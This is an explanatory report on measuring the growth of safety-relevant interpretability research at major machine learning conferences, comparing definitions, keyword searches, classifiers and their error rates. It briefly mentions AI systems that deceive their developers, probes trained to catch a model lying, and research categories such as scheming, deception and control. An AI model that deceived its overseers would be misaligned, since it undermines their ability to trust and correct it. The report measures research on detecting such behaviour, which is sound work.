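# Measuring the growth of safety-relevant interpretability research in mainstream machine learning

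## What counts as safety-relevant interpretability, and how papers are counted

Interpretability is the study of why trained machine learning models behave as they do, and of the computations inside them that produce this behaviour. It is needed because a neural network's millions or billions of parameters are set by a training process, and the resulting numbers are hard to understand even for someone who can inspect them all. Some researchers are curious about how the models work, some want to give doctors or loan applicants a reason for a decision, and some hope to notice that an AI system is deceptive or dangerous before it does harm. That last hope has made interpretability one of the main branches of AI safety research.

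Several groups have tried to measure how much safety-relevant interpretability research has appeared since about 2020 at the main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and the leading conferences on language processing (ACL and EMNLP). Each group had to decide which papers belong to the field and how to find them, and either decision can change the count severalfold.

### Three overlapping fields

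Broadly, interpretability covers any research that explains a trained model's behaviour or its internal computation. Some of this research doesn't examine the model's internals. It has found, for instance, that image models tend to recognise elephants by the texture of their hide rather than by their shape. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites this finding to show that models and people can reach the same answer in different ways.

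Explainable AI is an older and larger literature on methods that justify a model's individual predictions to the people who use them. These methods typically produce a saliency map, which colours each pixel of an image according to an estimate of how strongly it affected the model's output. In a photograph labelled "dog", for example, the area around the muzzle might be highlighted.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the computations a network performs by studying its weights (the parameters) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a small language model. After processing the name "Dursley", split into the pieces "D", "urs" and "ley", the model predicts "urs" when "D" appears again. Two attention heads,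 components that carry information from one position in the text to another, produce this prediction. The earlier head attaches to "urs" the information that "D" came before it. When "D" appears again, the later head locates the position carrying this information and raises the probability of "urs" as the next piece. This kind of pathway is called a circuit. Because the research requires access to the weights, researchers outside the AI companies mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

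The name "mechanistic interpretability" comes from the Circuits articles on image models, which OpenAI researchers began to publish online in 2020. Some of those researchers moved to Anthropic, and from 2021 the Transformer Circuits articles applied the approach to language models. The label has since spread well beyond that group. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four current uses. The strictest requires a claim about causes inside the network, and the loosest includes all interpretability research.

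Researchers also disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability is part of explainable AI. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat it as a part. They found 617 explainability papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024, and used a language model to label them. It labeled 19% as mechanistic, 18% as saliency or feature attribution, and 31% as concept-based, and a paper could have more than one label. Counting only the mechanistic papers would give a total of about 117 instead of 617.

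### Three tests of safety relevance

Safety-relevant interpretability is harder still to mark off. A counter can apply three tests, and they often disagree.

Under the topic test, a paper counts if its method or finding could help make AI systems safe, whatever its authors intended. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, applies this test broadly. Its definition in *How we define AI safety* covers research on making AI systems do their intended job with few bad side effects, and "AI explainability" usually qualifies.

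Under the motive test, a paper counts if its authors present it as safety work. This follows researchers' own descriptions of their work, but a sentence about risk is easy to add, and authors may add more of them when safety is in fashion. ETO guards against this by requiring safety to be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article is not enough.

Under the backing test, a paper counts if a safety organisation employs or funds its authors. A safety organisation is a laboratory team, non-profit, fellowship or institute whose stated purpose includes reducing risks from advanced AI. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly defines its scope by company.

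Four kinds of paper show how the tests pull apart. The verdicts are for typical cases, and individual papers will differ.

| Paper | Topic | Motive | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map for medical images | Yes, if all explainability counts | Patient safety, not risks from advanced AI | No |
| Probing study of syntax | Disputed | No | No |
| Method for editing facts in a model | Yes | Depends on the paper | Depends on whether grants count |
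| Sparse autoencoder paper from a university | Yes | Depends on the paper | No by employer, possibly by grant |

The medical saliency map falls within ETO's definition. It would probably not count as safety research in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post that has a class for "reliability & XAI" (explainable AI) separate from safety. Both decisions are reasonable, because a map that helps a radiologist catch a wrong diagnosis makes an AI system safer but has little to do with AI systems that mislead their developers.

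A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. If the probe can tell which noun is the subject of a sentence, the activations carry that information. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) called the relevance of this kind of work particularly unclear, because research on how language models represent language helps people understand the models, yet it sat among general papers on building and testing them. They judged relevance in interpretability "far more of a judgment call" than in research on robustness. The same technique becomes a safety tool when the probe is trained to detect whether a statement is a lie. A study that probes for syntax passes the topic test if the test applies to methods, but probably fails if it applies to findings.

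Fact-editing methods alter a model's weights so that it gives, say, the name of a new prime minister. Sharkey and colleagues list editing parameters to change behaviour among the goals of mechanistic interpretability, and such methods might be used to remove dangerous knowledge. They also save companies the cost of retraining. It is unsettled whether fact editing counts as interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the field, classed one technique as mechanistic in a popular guide but excluded ROME, a fact-editing method that uses it.

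A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept. Anthropic's results with the method in 2023 prompted much follow-up work. A university paper that improves the method is therefore close to safety research in origin and topic, even if its abstract covers only reconstruction error. It may also be hard to tell who backed the paper, since academics and company researchers write together. The paper by Sharkey and colleagues, for example, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the non-profit Apollo Research, MIT and Tel Aviv University.

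### Finding the papers

The simplest way to find papers is to search for a term. This takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but the results depend almost entirely on the words chosen. The 2026 essay *A genealogy of AI safety* dropped the word "interpretability" because it matched almost all of general machine learning, and used narrower terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders" instead. Toner and Acharya used search terms only to find citation-linked clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a safety keyword, then screened those clusters by hand. This let them include papers that used other words for the same subject. They estimated that 86% and 79% of the papers in the two interpretability clusters they kept were relevant.

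Counting papers by submission track leaves the classification to their authors, who choose a track when they submit. ACL and EMNLP have had a track for interpretability and analysis since 2020, and *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is based on these labels. The track broadly covers all work that aims at a deeper understanding of language-processing systems. Its boundaries also shift. Official track names changed so much between 2018 and 2023 that Mosbach and colleagues had to map them onto 27 standard ones.

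Where no track exists, a classifier can be trained to reproduce human labels. ETO's *Documentation* describes one for AI safety as a whole. Staff labelled 2,806 articles as safety or not, wrote rules that predicted the labels, and trained a statistical model on the output of the rules. When other researchers independently relabelled 256 of the articles, their labels matched the originals in only 75% of cases, so the human labels do not give the classifier a consistent standard to match.

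The newest counts use a large language model to classify papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used one to sort every accepted paper by its title and abstract. Moshkovitz and colleagues first searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and their nouns, then had a language model decide which papers were really about explaining models. They checked the model's answers on 25 randomly chosen pairs of a paper and a question, and agreed with 22 (88%). With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The check also covered only papers already in the set, so it doesn't measure how many explainability papers the filter missed.

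### Precision, recall and the measured count

Two numbers describe the errors of any such method. Precision is the fraction of flagged papers that belong to the topic. Recall is the fraction of the topic's papers that the method flags. The number of correctly flagged papers equals the true count times recall, and it also equals the measured count times precision. Setting the two equal gives

measured count = true count × recall / precision.

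On its validation articles, ETO's classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. For every 100 true safety articles, it would flag about 80 of them plus 29 others, for a total of 109. That total is only 9% too high because the 20 missed articles offset most of the 29 false positives, but more than a quarter of the flagged articles are not safety articles.

Classification errors distort the measured growth rate only if they change over time. If precision and recall stay the same from year to year, they cancel when one year's count is divided by another's, so even a poor classifier gives the right growth rate. Suppose that 200 papers analyse the internals of language models in each of 2021 and 2024, and that we count them by searching for "mechanistic interpretability". If a fifth of these papers use the phrase in 2021 and three fifths in 2024, and precision is 80% in both years,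 the measured count rises from 200 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 50 to 200 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 150. The count triples even though the number of relevant papers is the same.

The figures are invented, but Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many researchers who had long studied language models did begin to use the term "mechanistic interpretability" to signal that they were part of the new conversation.

Precision can change even when the vocabulary and the classifier stay the same, because false positives can easily outnumber the relevant papers when a topic is rare. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* flagged 26 papers out of 3,669 in 2020 and 744 out of 12,249 in 2025. If its language model had wrongly flagged one paper in 200, false positives would make up about 18 of the 26 papers in 2020 and about 61 of the 744 in 2025. The number of true safety papers would then have grown more than eightyfold, while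 the measured count grew 29-fold. So a classifier with a small, steady false-positive rate tends to understate the growth of a young field, whereas a search term that is becoming more popular overstates it.

### Count and share

The conferences themselves have grown, and a count alone cannot separate a rising interest in one topic from a rising tide of papers. The share, meaning the papers on a topic divided by all papers at the same venues in the same year, can. The two are linked exactly:

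growth in count = growth in all papers × growth in share.

Between 2020 and 2025, the last year with all three conferences complete, the LessWrong post's count of safety papers grew 28.6-fold. The total number of accepted papers grew 3.3-fold, so the safety share rose 8.6-fold, from 0.7% to 6.1%. On a logarithmic scale, larger conferences account for a little over a third of the growth in the count. The growth figure is also sensitive to the small 2020 count, because four more safety papers that year would have lowered it from 28.6 to 24.8.

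Readers need the count to judge how much research there is to build on, and the share to judge whether the field has drawn researchers away from other subjects. Using shares doesn't remove classification errors, because imperfect recall and precision still distort the numerator.

### Where the papers appear

A conference's main track consists of its fully reviewed papers. Acceptance rates at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have stayed between 20% and 30%, so a main-track count depends on what reviewers accept as well as what researchers submit. Workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to a conference, usually have lighter review and take up new topics sooner. Preprints, which authors post publicly before or without peer review, appear even earlier and include work that conferences reject. The same paper can appear in all three forms, so a count that combines them has to remove duplicates and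 choose one date for each paper. ETO uses the earliest year it can find. Combining them also produces very different totals. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, across all English-language literature and under its broad definition, while the LessWrong post found 215 safety papers at its three conferences from 2019 to 2023.

Articles on the web are the hardest to count, and they matter most for mechanistic interpretability. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most research from that community appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops until mid-2023. Some members opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. The Circuits and Transformer Circuits articles came out on the web, so a count of main-track papers omits them. Lists compiled by hand can include such work, but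 they also lean towards conventional research. Arb Research includes blog posts in its 2025 review of the safety field, but acknowledges that it mostly captures problems on which people can already write papers.

The move from blogs to conferences affects the figures in the same way as a change of vocabulary. If a count of main-track papers stands in for all mechanistic work, its recall rises when researchers start submitting to NeurIPS instead of posting on a forum. The count then goes up even if the amount of research stays the same.

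## Counts made with search terms

For 2024, a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, a database of journals and conference proceedings, returned 23 publications. A keyword count at five leading conferences found 27 papers, and a query of arXiv, the site where most machine learning preprints appear, found about 257.

| Year | Web of Science | Five conferences, main track | arXiv query |
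|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | – | 34 |
| 2021 | – | – | 69 |
| 2022 | 3 | – | 81 |
| 2023 | 9 | 13 | 125 |
| 2024 | 23 | 27 | 257 |
| 2025 | – | 100 | 657 |

The growth rates are closer together than the totals. From 2023 to 2024 the count rose 2.6-fold in Web of Science and 2.1-fold in the other two. This agreement is weak evidence because two of the three series start from very small numbers. If Web of Science had returned 13 papers for 2023 instead of 9, its growth would have been 1.8-fold.

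### Web of Science

The lowest figures come from Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's (2025) literature survey in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review of mechanistic interpretability methods. They searched three databases and ran into two opposite problems, which they call broadness and exclusion.

The phrase is broad, so it also matches papers from other fields. In biology, physics and engineering, a mechanistic model is one built from known causes, such as equations for how a tumour grows, and researchers in those fields also care whether their models are interpretable. Most of the results from PubMed, a medical database, were of this kind. One combined machine learning with mechanistic models of glioblastoma, a brain tumour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka left PubMed out of their results because they would have had to sort the papers by hand.

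Exclusion means that the search misses papers on the topic whose authors don't use the phrase. Some authors have never heard it, and others use methods such as probing that are older than the label. Adding "neural networks" to the search removed the tumour papers but made exclusion worse. For their main search, in the database Scopus, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka settled on "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and charted the results. The yearly numbers they print (3, 9 and 23) are from Web of Science, where they found the results accurate but sparse. These numbers are also somewhat uncertain, because they add up to 35, while the same paper reports 24 results for the phrase on 17 April 2025 and does not explain the difference.

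Web of Science seems to miss many mechanistic interpretability papers. It covers journals and proceedings from every discipline, so it should contain at least as many of these papers as five conferences do, but it returned fewer in both years that appear in the two counts. Either the database lacks many of the conference papers, or its records for them don't contain the search phrase. Some papers from late 2024 may also have been missing in spring 2025 because databases take time to add new proceedings. Blog and forum posts are not included.

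Older terms return far more publications in the same database. For 2024, "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963, about 85 times as many as "mechanistic interpretability", and "interpretable machine learning" returned 960. Between 2022 and 2024, the count for "mechanistic interpretability" grew 7.7-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for "explainable artificial intelligence", but the 7.7-fold figure is unreliable because the 2022 count was only three papers.

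### Preprints on arXiv

The arXiv series comes from a query of titles and abstracts in relevant subject categories. The query terms include "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" and "probing", but not "interpretability" alone, which is too general. The query returned 34 papers from 2020 and 657 from 2025, a 19-fold increase.

Index coverage explains part of the elevenfold gap between this query and Web of Science in 2024. The query includes rejected papers and workshop papers as well as those that eventually reach a conference or journal. Vocabulary explains another part, since a paper needs to match only one of several terms. A study that probes a language model for knowledge of syntax counts even if its authors would not call it mechanistic. That is probably why the query finds 34 papers from 2020, when few people outside a small group used the field's name. Some matches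 may also have nothing to do with classifiers trained on activations, because "probing" is an ordinary English word.

The choice of search terms affects the shape of the curve as well as its height, although the advice accompanying the query is to trust the shape more. Sparse autoencoders became a popular way to study language models after 2023, so a query that includes their name will find a larger fraction of the field's papers each year. Some of the rise from 125 to 657 papers may therefore come from higher recall rather than growth in the field.

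The same author ran a second query that combined many phrases specific to AI safety and counted each matching preprint once. The total rose 10.9-fold, from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, while the count for the interpretability query rose 9.5-fold over the same years. By these counts, interpretability grew about as fast as safety research as a whole. Safety vocabulary was also spreading in those years, so both figures probably overstate the growth in research.

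### Keywords at five conferences

The conference figures come from *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), in which Khanbayov and Kurban studied whether topics in AI grow gradually or in sudden jumps. They collected 80,814 main-track papers from 2017 to 2025 at ACL, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer vision conference CVPR, and labeled each paper by topic in three steps.

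First, a program called KeyBERT extracted candidate phrases from the paper's title and, where the authors had supplied them, its keywords. KeyBERT uses a language model to turn the text and each candidate phrase into vectors, *d* and *p*. It then ranks the phrases by cosine similarity,

cos(*p*, *d*) = *p* · *d* / (|*p*| |*d*|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A phrase scores highly if its meaning is close to that of the text as a whole. The ranking also penalises a phrase for resembling those already chosen, because otherwise a paper could end up with five versions of the same keyword.

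Second, Khanbayov and Kurban matched the phrases to a fixed list of labels for each conference (a controlled vocabulary), so that different spellings of one topic would count together. Third, they counted the papers with each label by year and venue.

For mechanistic interpretability this gave 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The five conferences accepted 12,121, 14,399 and 19,800 papers in those years, so the shares were about 0.11%, 0.19% and 0.51%. From 2023 to 2025 the count grew 7.7-fold, the conferences 1.6-fold and the share 4.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the growth in the count came from larger conferences and the rest from the label's rising share. That rise overstates the growth of the research to the extent that authors were adopting the term for work they would have done anyway.

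The count is almost certainly too low. A method that uses only titles and keywords will usually miss a paper that mentions mechanistic interpretability only in its abstract. The second step also leaves some equivalent labels unmerged, such as "diffusion model" and "diffusion models", which appear separately in the ranking of topics. The single label "reinforcement learning" covers about 595 papers in 2025, but all the reinforcement learning labels together cover about 1,202. For language models, the main label covers 1,296 papers, while 3,720 have a keyword that contains "language model". If papers on model internals are similarly scattered over "sparse autoencoders", "circuits" and other labels, the true number in 2025 could easily be 200 or 300. Khanbayov and Kurban did not measure the precision or recall of their labels, so there is no way to correct for this.

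These omissions also help explain why the 2025 count was 657 papers on arXiv and 100 at the conferences. The arXiv query searched abstracts and accepted several terms. It also did not restrict by venue, whereas the conference count leaves out workshops, EMNLP, and the "Findings" volumes, where language conferences publish papers that narrowly miss the main programme. Selective reviewing alone could account for much of the difference. Separating these causes would require matching the two lists paper by paper.

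### A test for topics about to surge

Khanbayov and Kurban also looked for signs that a topic is about to take off. They say that a topic "explodes" if its highest annual count in the following three years is at least three times its current count. Their early-warning test flags a topic that meets four conditions:

- It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- Its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
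- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the current year.

They applied the test to the 223 topics that had at least 10 papers in 2022, then checked what happened from 2023 to 2025. The test flagged 71 topics, of which 19 exploded and 52 did not. Its precision was therefore 27%, about twice the 13.5% expected from picking topics at random. It flagged 19 of the 30 topics that exploded, so its recall was 63%.

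Even this record may overstate how well the four conditions predict explosions. Khanbayov and Kurban set their thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021 so that the later years could serve as a fair test. But they chose the conditions after looking at five topics that had surged, including two that surged during the test period: large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting, a method for rendering scenes. The definition of an explosion is also easier to meet than it sounds, because the conferences themselves grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025. A topic that kept the same share would also have grown 2.3-fold, and one whose share rose by about a third would have tripled.

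In the 2025 data, 126 topics passed the test, including mechanistic interpretability. Khanbayov and Kurban project that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, which would require the count to grow 1.7-fold to 2.2-fold a year. It grew 2.1-fold in 2024 and 3.7-fold in 2025, so the projection assumes that growth will slow and is quite cautious in that respect. They expect a long rise because larger and more consequential models create more pressure to understand them. That is plausible, but they don't derive the range from it or from any fitted curve.

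The test gives the projection little support. Going from 100 papers to 300 is the tripling that the test is meant to predict, and only 27% of flagged topics tripled within three years. Taken alone, the test suggests about a one in four chance of reaching even the bottom of the range by 2028, a year later than projected. Mechanistic interpretability has recently grown faster than the test requires, which may improve its chances. Two topics that failed to triple still more than doubled. Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on many separate devices, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 count, and contrastive learning, which trains models to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones, peaked at 2.1 times. Similar growth would bring mechanistic interpretability to 210 to 250 papers a year. If the conferences keep growing at their average rate since 2017, about 30% a year, it would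 reach roughly 170 papers in 2027 even if its share of papers stayed the same. A further increase is therefore a reasonable expectation, but the projected 300 to 500 is an informed guess.

One topic the test missed is plain "interpretability". Its count rose 4.4-fold from 2022 to its peak in the next three years, well above the threshold for an explosion. It failed the first condition, which admits only new terms, because the keyword was already in use before 2020. If the peak came in 2025, conference growth accounts for a factor of 2.3, and the share of papers with the label nearly doubled. If researchers had only been replacing an old label with a new one, "interpretability" should have stagnated while "mechanistic interpretability" rose. Both grew, although some of the growth may be the same papers counted twice, since a paper can carry both labels.

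### The literature that was already there

Interpretability was an established conference topic before the term "mechanistic interpretability" spread. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed explainable AI papers from 2014 to 2020 at twelve computer science conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL and CVPR. They searched titles for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret" and got 606 results. After removing workshop papers, tutorials and similar items, they read the remaining 494 and kept 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine learning model. Of those, 312 introduced a new method.

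The manual check found that more than a quarter of the 494 papers were about something else, so even a sensible title search can be imprecise. It can also miss relevant papers. "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks", a 2014 study, is the most cited paper in the interpretability clusters that Toner and Acharya found, but none of the three word stems would match its title.

Of the 361 papers, only 5 appeared in 2014 and 3 in 2015. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the topic was less popular then, or that authors had not yet begun to use these words. The count rose steadily from 2016, with a marked jump in 2018. NeurIPS published the most, and growth looked exponential at ACL and ICML but not across all twelve conferences combined. The average from 2016 to 2020 was about 70 papers a year. That is more than twice the 27 papers labelled as mechanistic interpretability at five conferences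 in 2024, even though the older papers had to pass a much stricter check.

Most of the methods in the review, however, explain single predictions, and the most common kind of explanation is a score for how much each input feature mattered. These are typical aims of explainable AI, so the review provides a baseline for interpretability in the broad sense, but not for the study of circuits and features inside networks.

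Later counts suggest that the broad literature kept growing. Moshkovitz and colleagues found 617 explainability papers at only three conferences in 2023 and 2024, far more than Nauta and colleagues found at twelve conferences over seven years. Part of the difference is due to method, because Moshkovitz and colleagues searched abstracts, and many more papers mention interpretability in the abstract than in the title.

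### Safety research under a wide definition

Totals are much larger again when they cover all safety research and draw on all scholarly publications. Toner and Acharya found 15,197 papers in eight clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods by which a system learns what people want it to do). The two interpretability clusters held 5,004 papers. One had 3,521 papers on a range of techniques for making machine learning models easier to understand, and the other had 1,483 on extracting decision rules from neural networks. Applying Toner and Acharya's estimates of relevance leaves roughly 4,200 papers on interpretability.

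This is more than ten times what Nauta and colleagues found for a broadly similar subject, mainly because of coverage. Toner and Acharya used a merged collection that included Web of Science, arXiv and a large Chinese database, and they did not limit it to leading conferences. Their clusters also included papers that use none of the search terms, but the total leaves out relevant papers in clusters devoted mainly to other subjects. Even with this coverage, the eight clusters made up less than 1% of the more than 1.9 million papers in AI clusters. Nobody can repeat the count exactly, because a major update in August 2021 regrouped the papers and the original clusters no longer exist.

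ETO, part of the same Georgetown centre, uses a trained classifier to count a broader range of work. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias among its themes. That first edition estimated about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, and the next estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. The latest edition covers 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. ETO reports 11,829 articles with American authors in that edition, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of roughly 56,000. The Chinese figures, 6,772 articles and 12%, imply nearly the same total.

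The difference between two editions' totals is not a reliable measure of growth. The three editions seem to show the field almost doubling in two years, but their windows overlap by four or five years, so most of the articles in one total should also be in the next. In the second edition, 30% of about 45,000 articles, or some 13,500, had American authors. The latest edition has fewer, although it replaces 2018 with 2024, when researchers published far more. Unless ETO calculated the earlier percentage from a smaller set of articles, such as those with a known country, it must have changed its data or classification between editions.

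## Every accepted paper classified by a language model

Any count by search term depends on the words authors use. The AI Safety Research Tracker, the project behind the LessWrong counts of safety papers, tries to avoid this problem by using a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify each paper from its title and abstract. Its results, published in 2026, cover all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025.

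### Classes, subdomains and scores

The model assigned each paper to one of four classes:

- AI safety, which the developers narrow to "frontier & misalignment", meaning the most capable models and systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities, which has to hold everything else

The safety class is much narrower than ETO's definition, which covers most ways a deployed system can fail. In the tracker, a paper on false statements by language models belongs in the second class, and a paper on biased loan decisions in the third.

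The model then gave each safety paper one of 17 subdomains, such as interpretability or red-teaming, and a score on a seven-point rubric for how centrally the paper addresses safety. The headline count includes every paper in the safety class, whatever its score. The developers wanted to add a score for relevance to existential risk, but they found that language models judged this poorly and that human judgements sometimes contradicted each other. The count can therefore include papers on narrow topics with only a loose connection to realistic dangers. A separate search of the full texts for safety organisations and funders does not affect the count.

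Unlike a search for the word "interpretability", this method can count a study of circuits as interpretability even if the paper never uses the word. The same model, with the same instructions, also classified papers from every year. But nobody can tell in advance which abstracts the model will accept, whereas a keyword search follows an explicit rule.

### From 9 safety papers to 999

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
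|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The tracker's totals of accepted papers look sound. Khanbayov and Kurban collected papers from the same three conferences up to 2025, and their totals are within about 1% of the tracker's in every year except 2021, when the tracker has 7% more. Their 2025 total for ICLR is 3,703 papers, one fewer than ICLR (2026) reports in its fact sheet.

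The hundredfold rise since 2019 starts from only nine papers, so 2023 is a firmer base. Between 2023 and 2025 the number of safety papers grew 7.4-fold. The number of accepted papers grew 1.85-fold, and the share of safety papers grew almost exactly fourfold:

7.4 ≈ 1.85 × 4.0.

On a logarithmic scale, larger conferences account for about 31% of this growth and the rising share for the other 69%.

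Most of the rise in share happened from 2023 to 2024, when the share grew 2.7-fold. It grew 1.5-fold from 2024 to 2025. The count still doubled that year, but conference growth contributed nearly as much to the doubling as the rise in share did.

The 2026 count of 999 safety papers is not directly comparable with the 2025 count of 744, because it excludes NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences. The developers report similar safety shares at all three, so the 2025 count for ICLR and ICML alone can be roughly estimated. They accepted about 7,100 papers that year, and 6.1% of that is about 430 safety papers. By this estimate, the number of safety papers at these two conferences grew about 2.3-fold from 2025 to 2026, through a 1.7-fold increase in accepted papers and a 1.4-fold increase in the safety share. Growth was as fast as in the previous year, but most of it now came from the increased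 size of the conferences.

### Interpretability among the subdomains

| Subdomain | Papers | Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
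| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biorisk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

Interpretability is the largest subdomain, with 657 papers over the eight years. That is 28% of the 2,328 safety papers and 1.2% of all accepted papers. Alignment training, which covers methods for training models to behave as intended, is second. Adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023.

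The subdomain totals add up to 2,328, so each paper is assigned to exactly one subdomain. A paper that uses probes to catch a model lying could reasonably go under interpretability, monitoring, or scheming and deception. The interpretability count of 657 leaves out any such paper that the classifier put in another subdomain. If every paper in the other two subdomains used interpretability methods, including them would raise the count by 87, or 13%.

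The first table gives yearly figures only for safety as a whole, and the 657 interpretability papers are a total for all years, but together these figures limit when the interpretability papers could have appeared. From 2020 to 2022 there were 105 safety papers, and at most half were about interpretability, since more were about adversarial robustness. Even if every safety paper from 2019 and 2023 was about interpretability, at least 495 of the 657 must date from 2024 to 2026. Interpretability therefore made up between 23% and 31% of the safety papers in those three years.

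The conferences accepted more such papers over time, from at most 101 in 2023 to an average of at least 165 a year from 2024. If the share were 28% every year, there would be about 29 papers in 2023, 104 in 2024 and 210 in 2025, but actual growth could have been faster or slower.

### The border with explainable AI

The count depends heavily on which interpretability papers the model classifies as safety research. A method for finding concepts in a network's activations would probably count as explainable AI if the paper studied image classifiers, but as safety if it studied deceptive chat models. The developers call the border between these categories "inherently fuzzy".

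Many papers lie near the border of the safety class. Moshkovitz and colleagues drew their 617 explainability papers from the proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML for 2023 and 2024 and, according to their results by conference, ICLR for 2024 and 2025. If the tracker's safety shares were the same at each conference, and 28% of safety papers were on interpretability, the tracker would have about 190 interpretability papers from these proceedings. More than two thirds of the explainability papers would then lie outside the safety class. Moving a tenth of those papers into the class would raise the interpretability count by more than a fifth.

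Much of the outside work probably has little to do with frontier models. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 46% of the papers in their sample had applications in computer vision and 26% in pure language processing. The imbalance was likely greater in earlier years, before language models became the main object of study. Nauta and colleagues found about 70 explainable AI papers a year at twelve conferences from 2016 to 2020, many of them at NeurIPS. The tracker has at most 52 interpretability papers from its three conferences for 2020 to 2022, although it searched abstracts as well as titles. So these venues were already publishing many interpretability papers, and the classifier placed most of them outside its interpretability category.

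Some of the measured growth may therefore come from researchers who kept their methods but changed the models they studied. A saliency paper on an image classifier in 2020 and one on a language model in 2025 could easily be classified differently. The evidence for this shift in the explainability literature is mixed. Among the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, the share with applications in language processing rose from 11% to 32% at ICML between 2023 and 2024. It stayed at 23% at NeurIPS, and rose from 32% to 34% at ICLR a year later.

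Whether this counts as real growth depends on the purpose of the count. A funder who wants to know how much research could help people understand dangerous models should include the papers that switched, because a method that works on a language model is more useful for this. But someone who wants to know how many more people took up interpretability should leave them out.

### How far to trust the classifier

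The developers published their prompts, their data and the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so anyone can look up a classification and dispute it. They revised the prompt until the model classified papers according to their criteria. But they report no comparison with human labels and no figures for precision or recall.

Other projects show that such a comparison is feasible. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) used a language model to study how well authors document their research in 56,800 papers from five AI conferences, a set almost the same size as the tracker's. It validated the results against manually annotated datasets. Mosbach and colleagues labelled 556 papers by hand to test a classifier for the interpretability track at language conferences.

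Only 50 of those 556 papers were about interpretability and analysis. A classifier that rejected every paper would have been right 91% of the time, which is why Mosbach and colleagues also calculated precision and recall. The problem is worse for the tracker, where safety papers make up 4.2% of the total. A model that never found any would agree with human readers on about 96% of papers, so the overall agreement rate would be almost useless for judging how well a model finds safety papers.

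Recall is harder to measure than precision. The tracker left 53,466 papers outside the safety class. If one in a hundred of those were a safety paper, the model would have missed about 535, and its recall would be no higher than 81%. But a reader who checked a random hundred of the rejected papers would find only one on average, and often none. A useful estimate would require checking several hundred rejected papers from each period.

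Human review of the flagged papers cannot fill this gap, because it can correct a paper's category but cannot find papers that were never collected. In its study of AI companies, IAPS had GPT-4o suggest a category for each paper, and its researchers reviewed the suggestions and changed some of them. One reader still objected that mechanistic interpretability papers from Google DeepMind were missing.

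A second model would provide a cheaper check. The developer of *The Guardrail*, a website that curates AI safety research, used Gemini 3 Flash to tag papers from NeurIPS and ICLR 2025. The developer reports no error rates, saying only that the model "isn't perfect" but catches most relevant work. Comparing the two sets of tags would show how much the 2025 count depends on the choice of model and prompt, although two language models can make the same mistakes.

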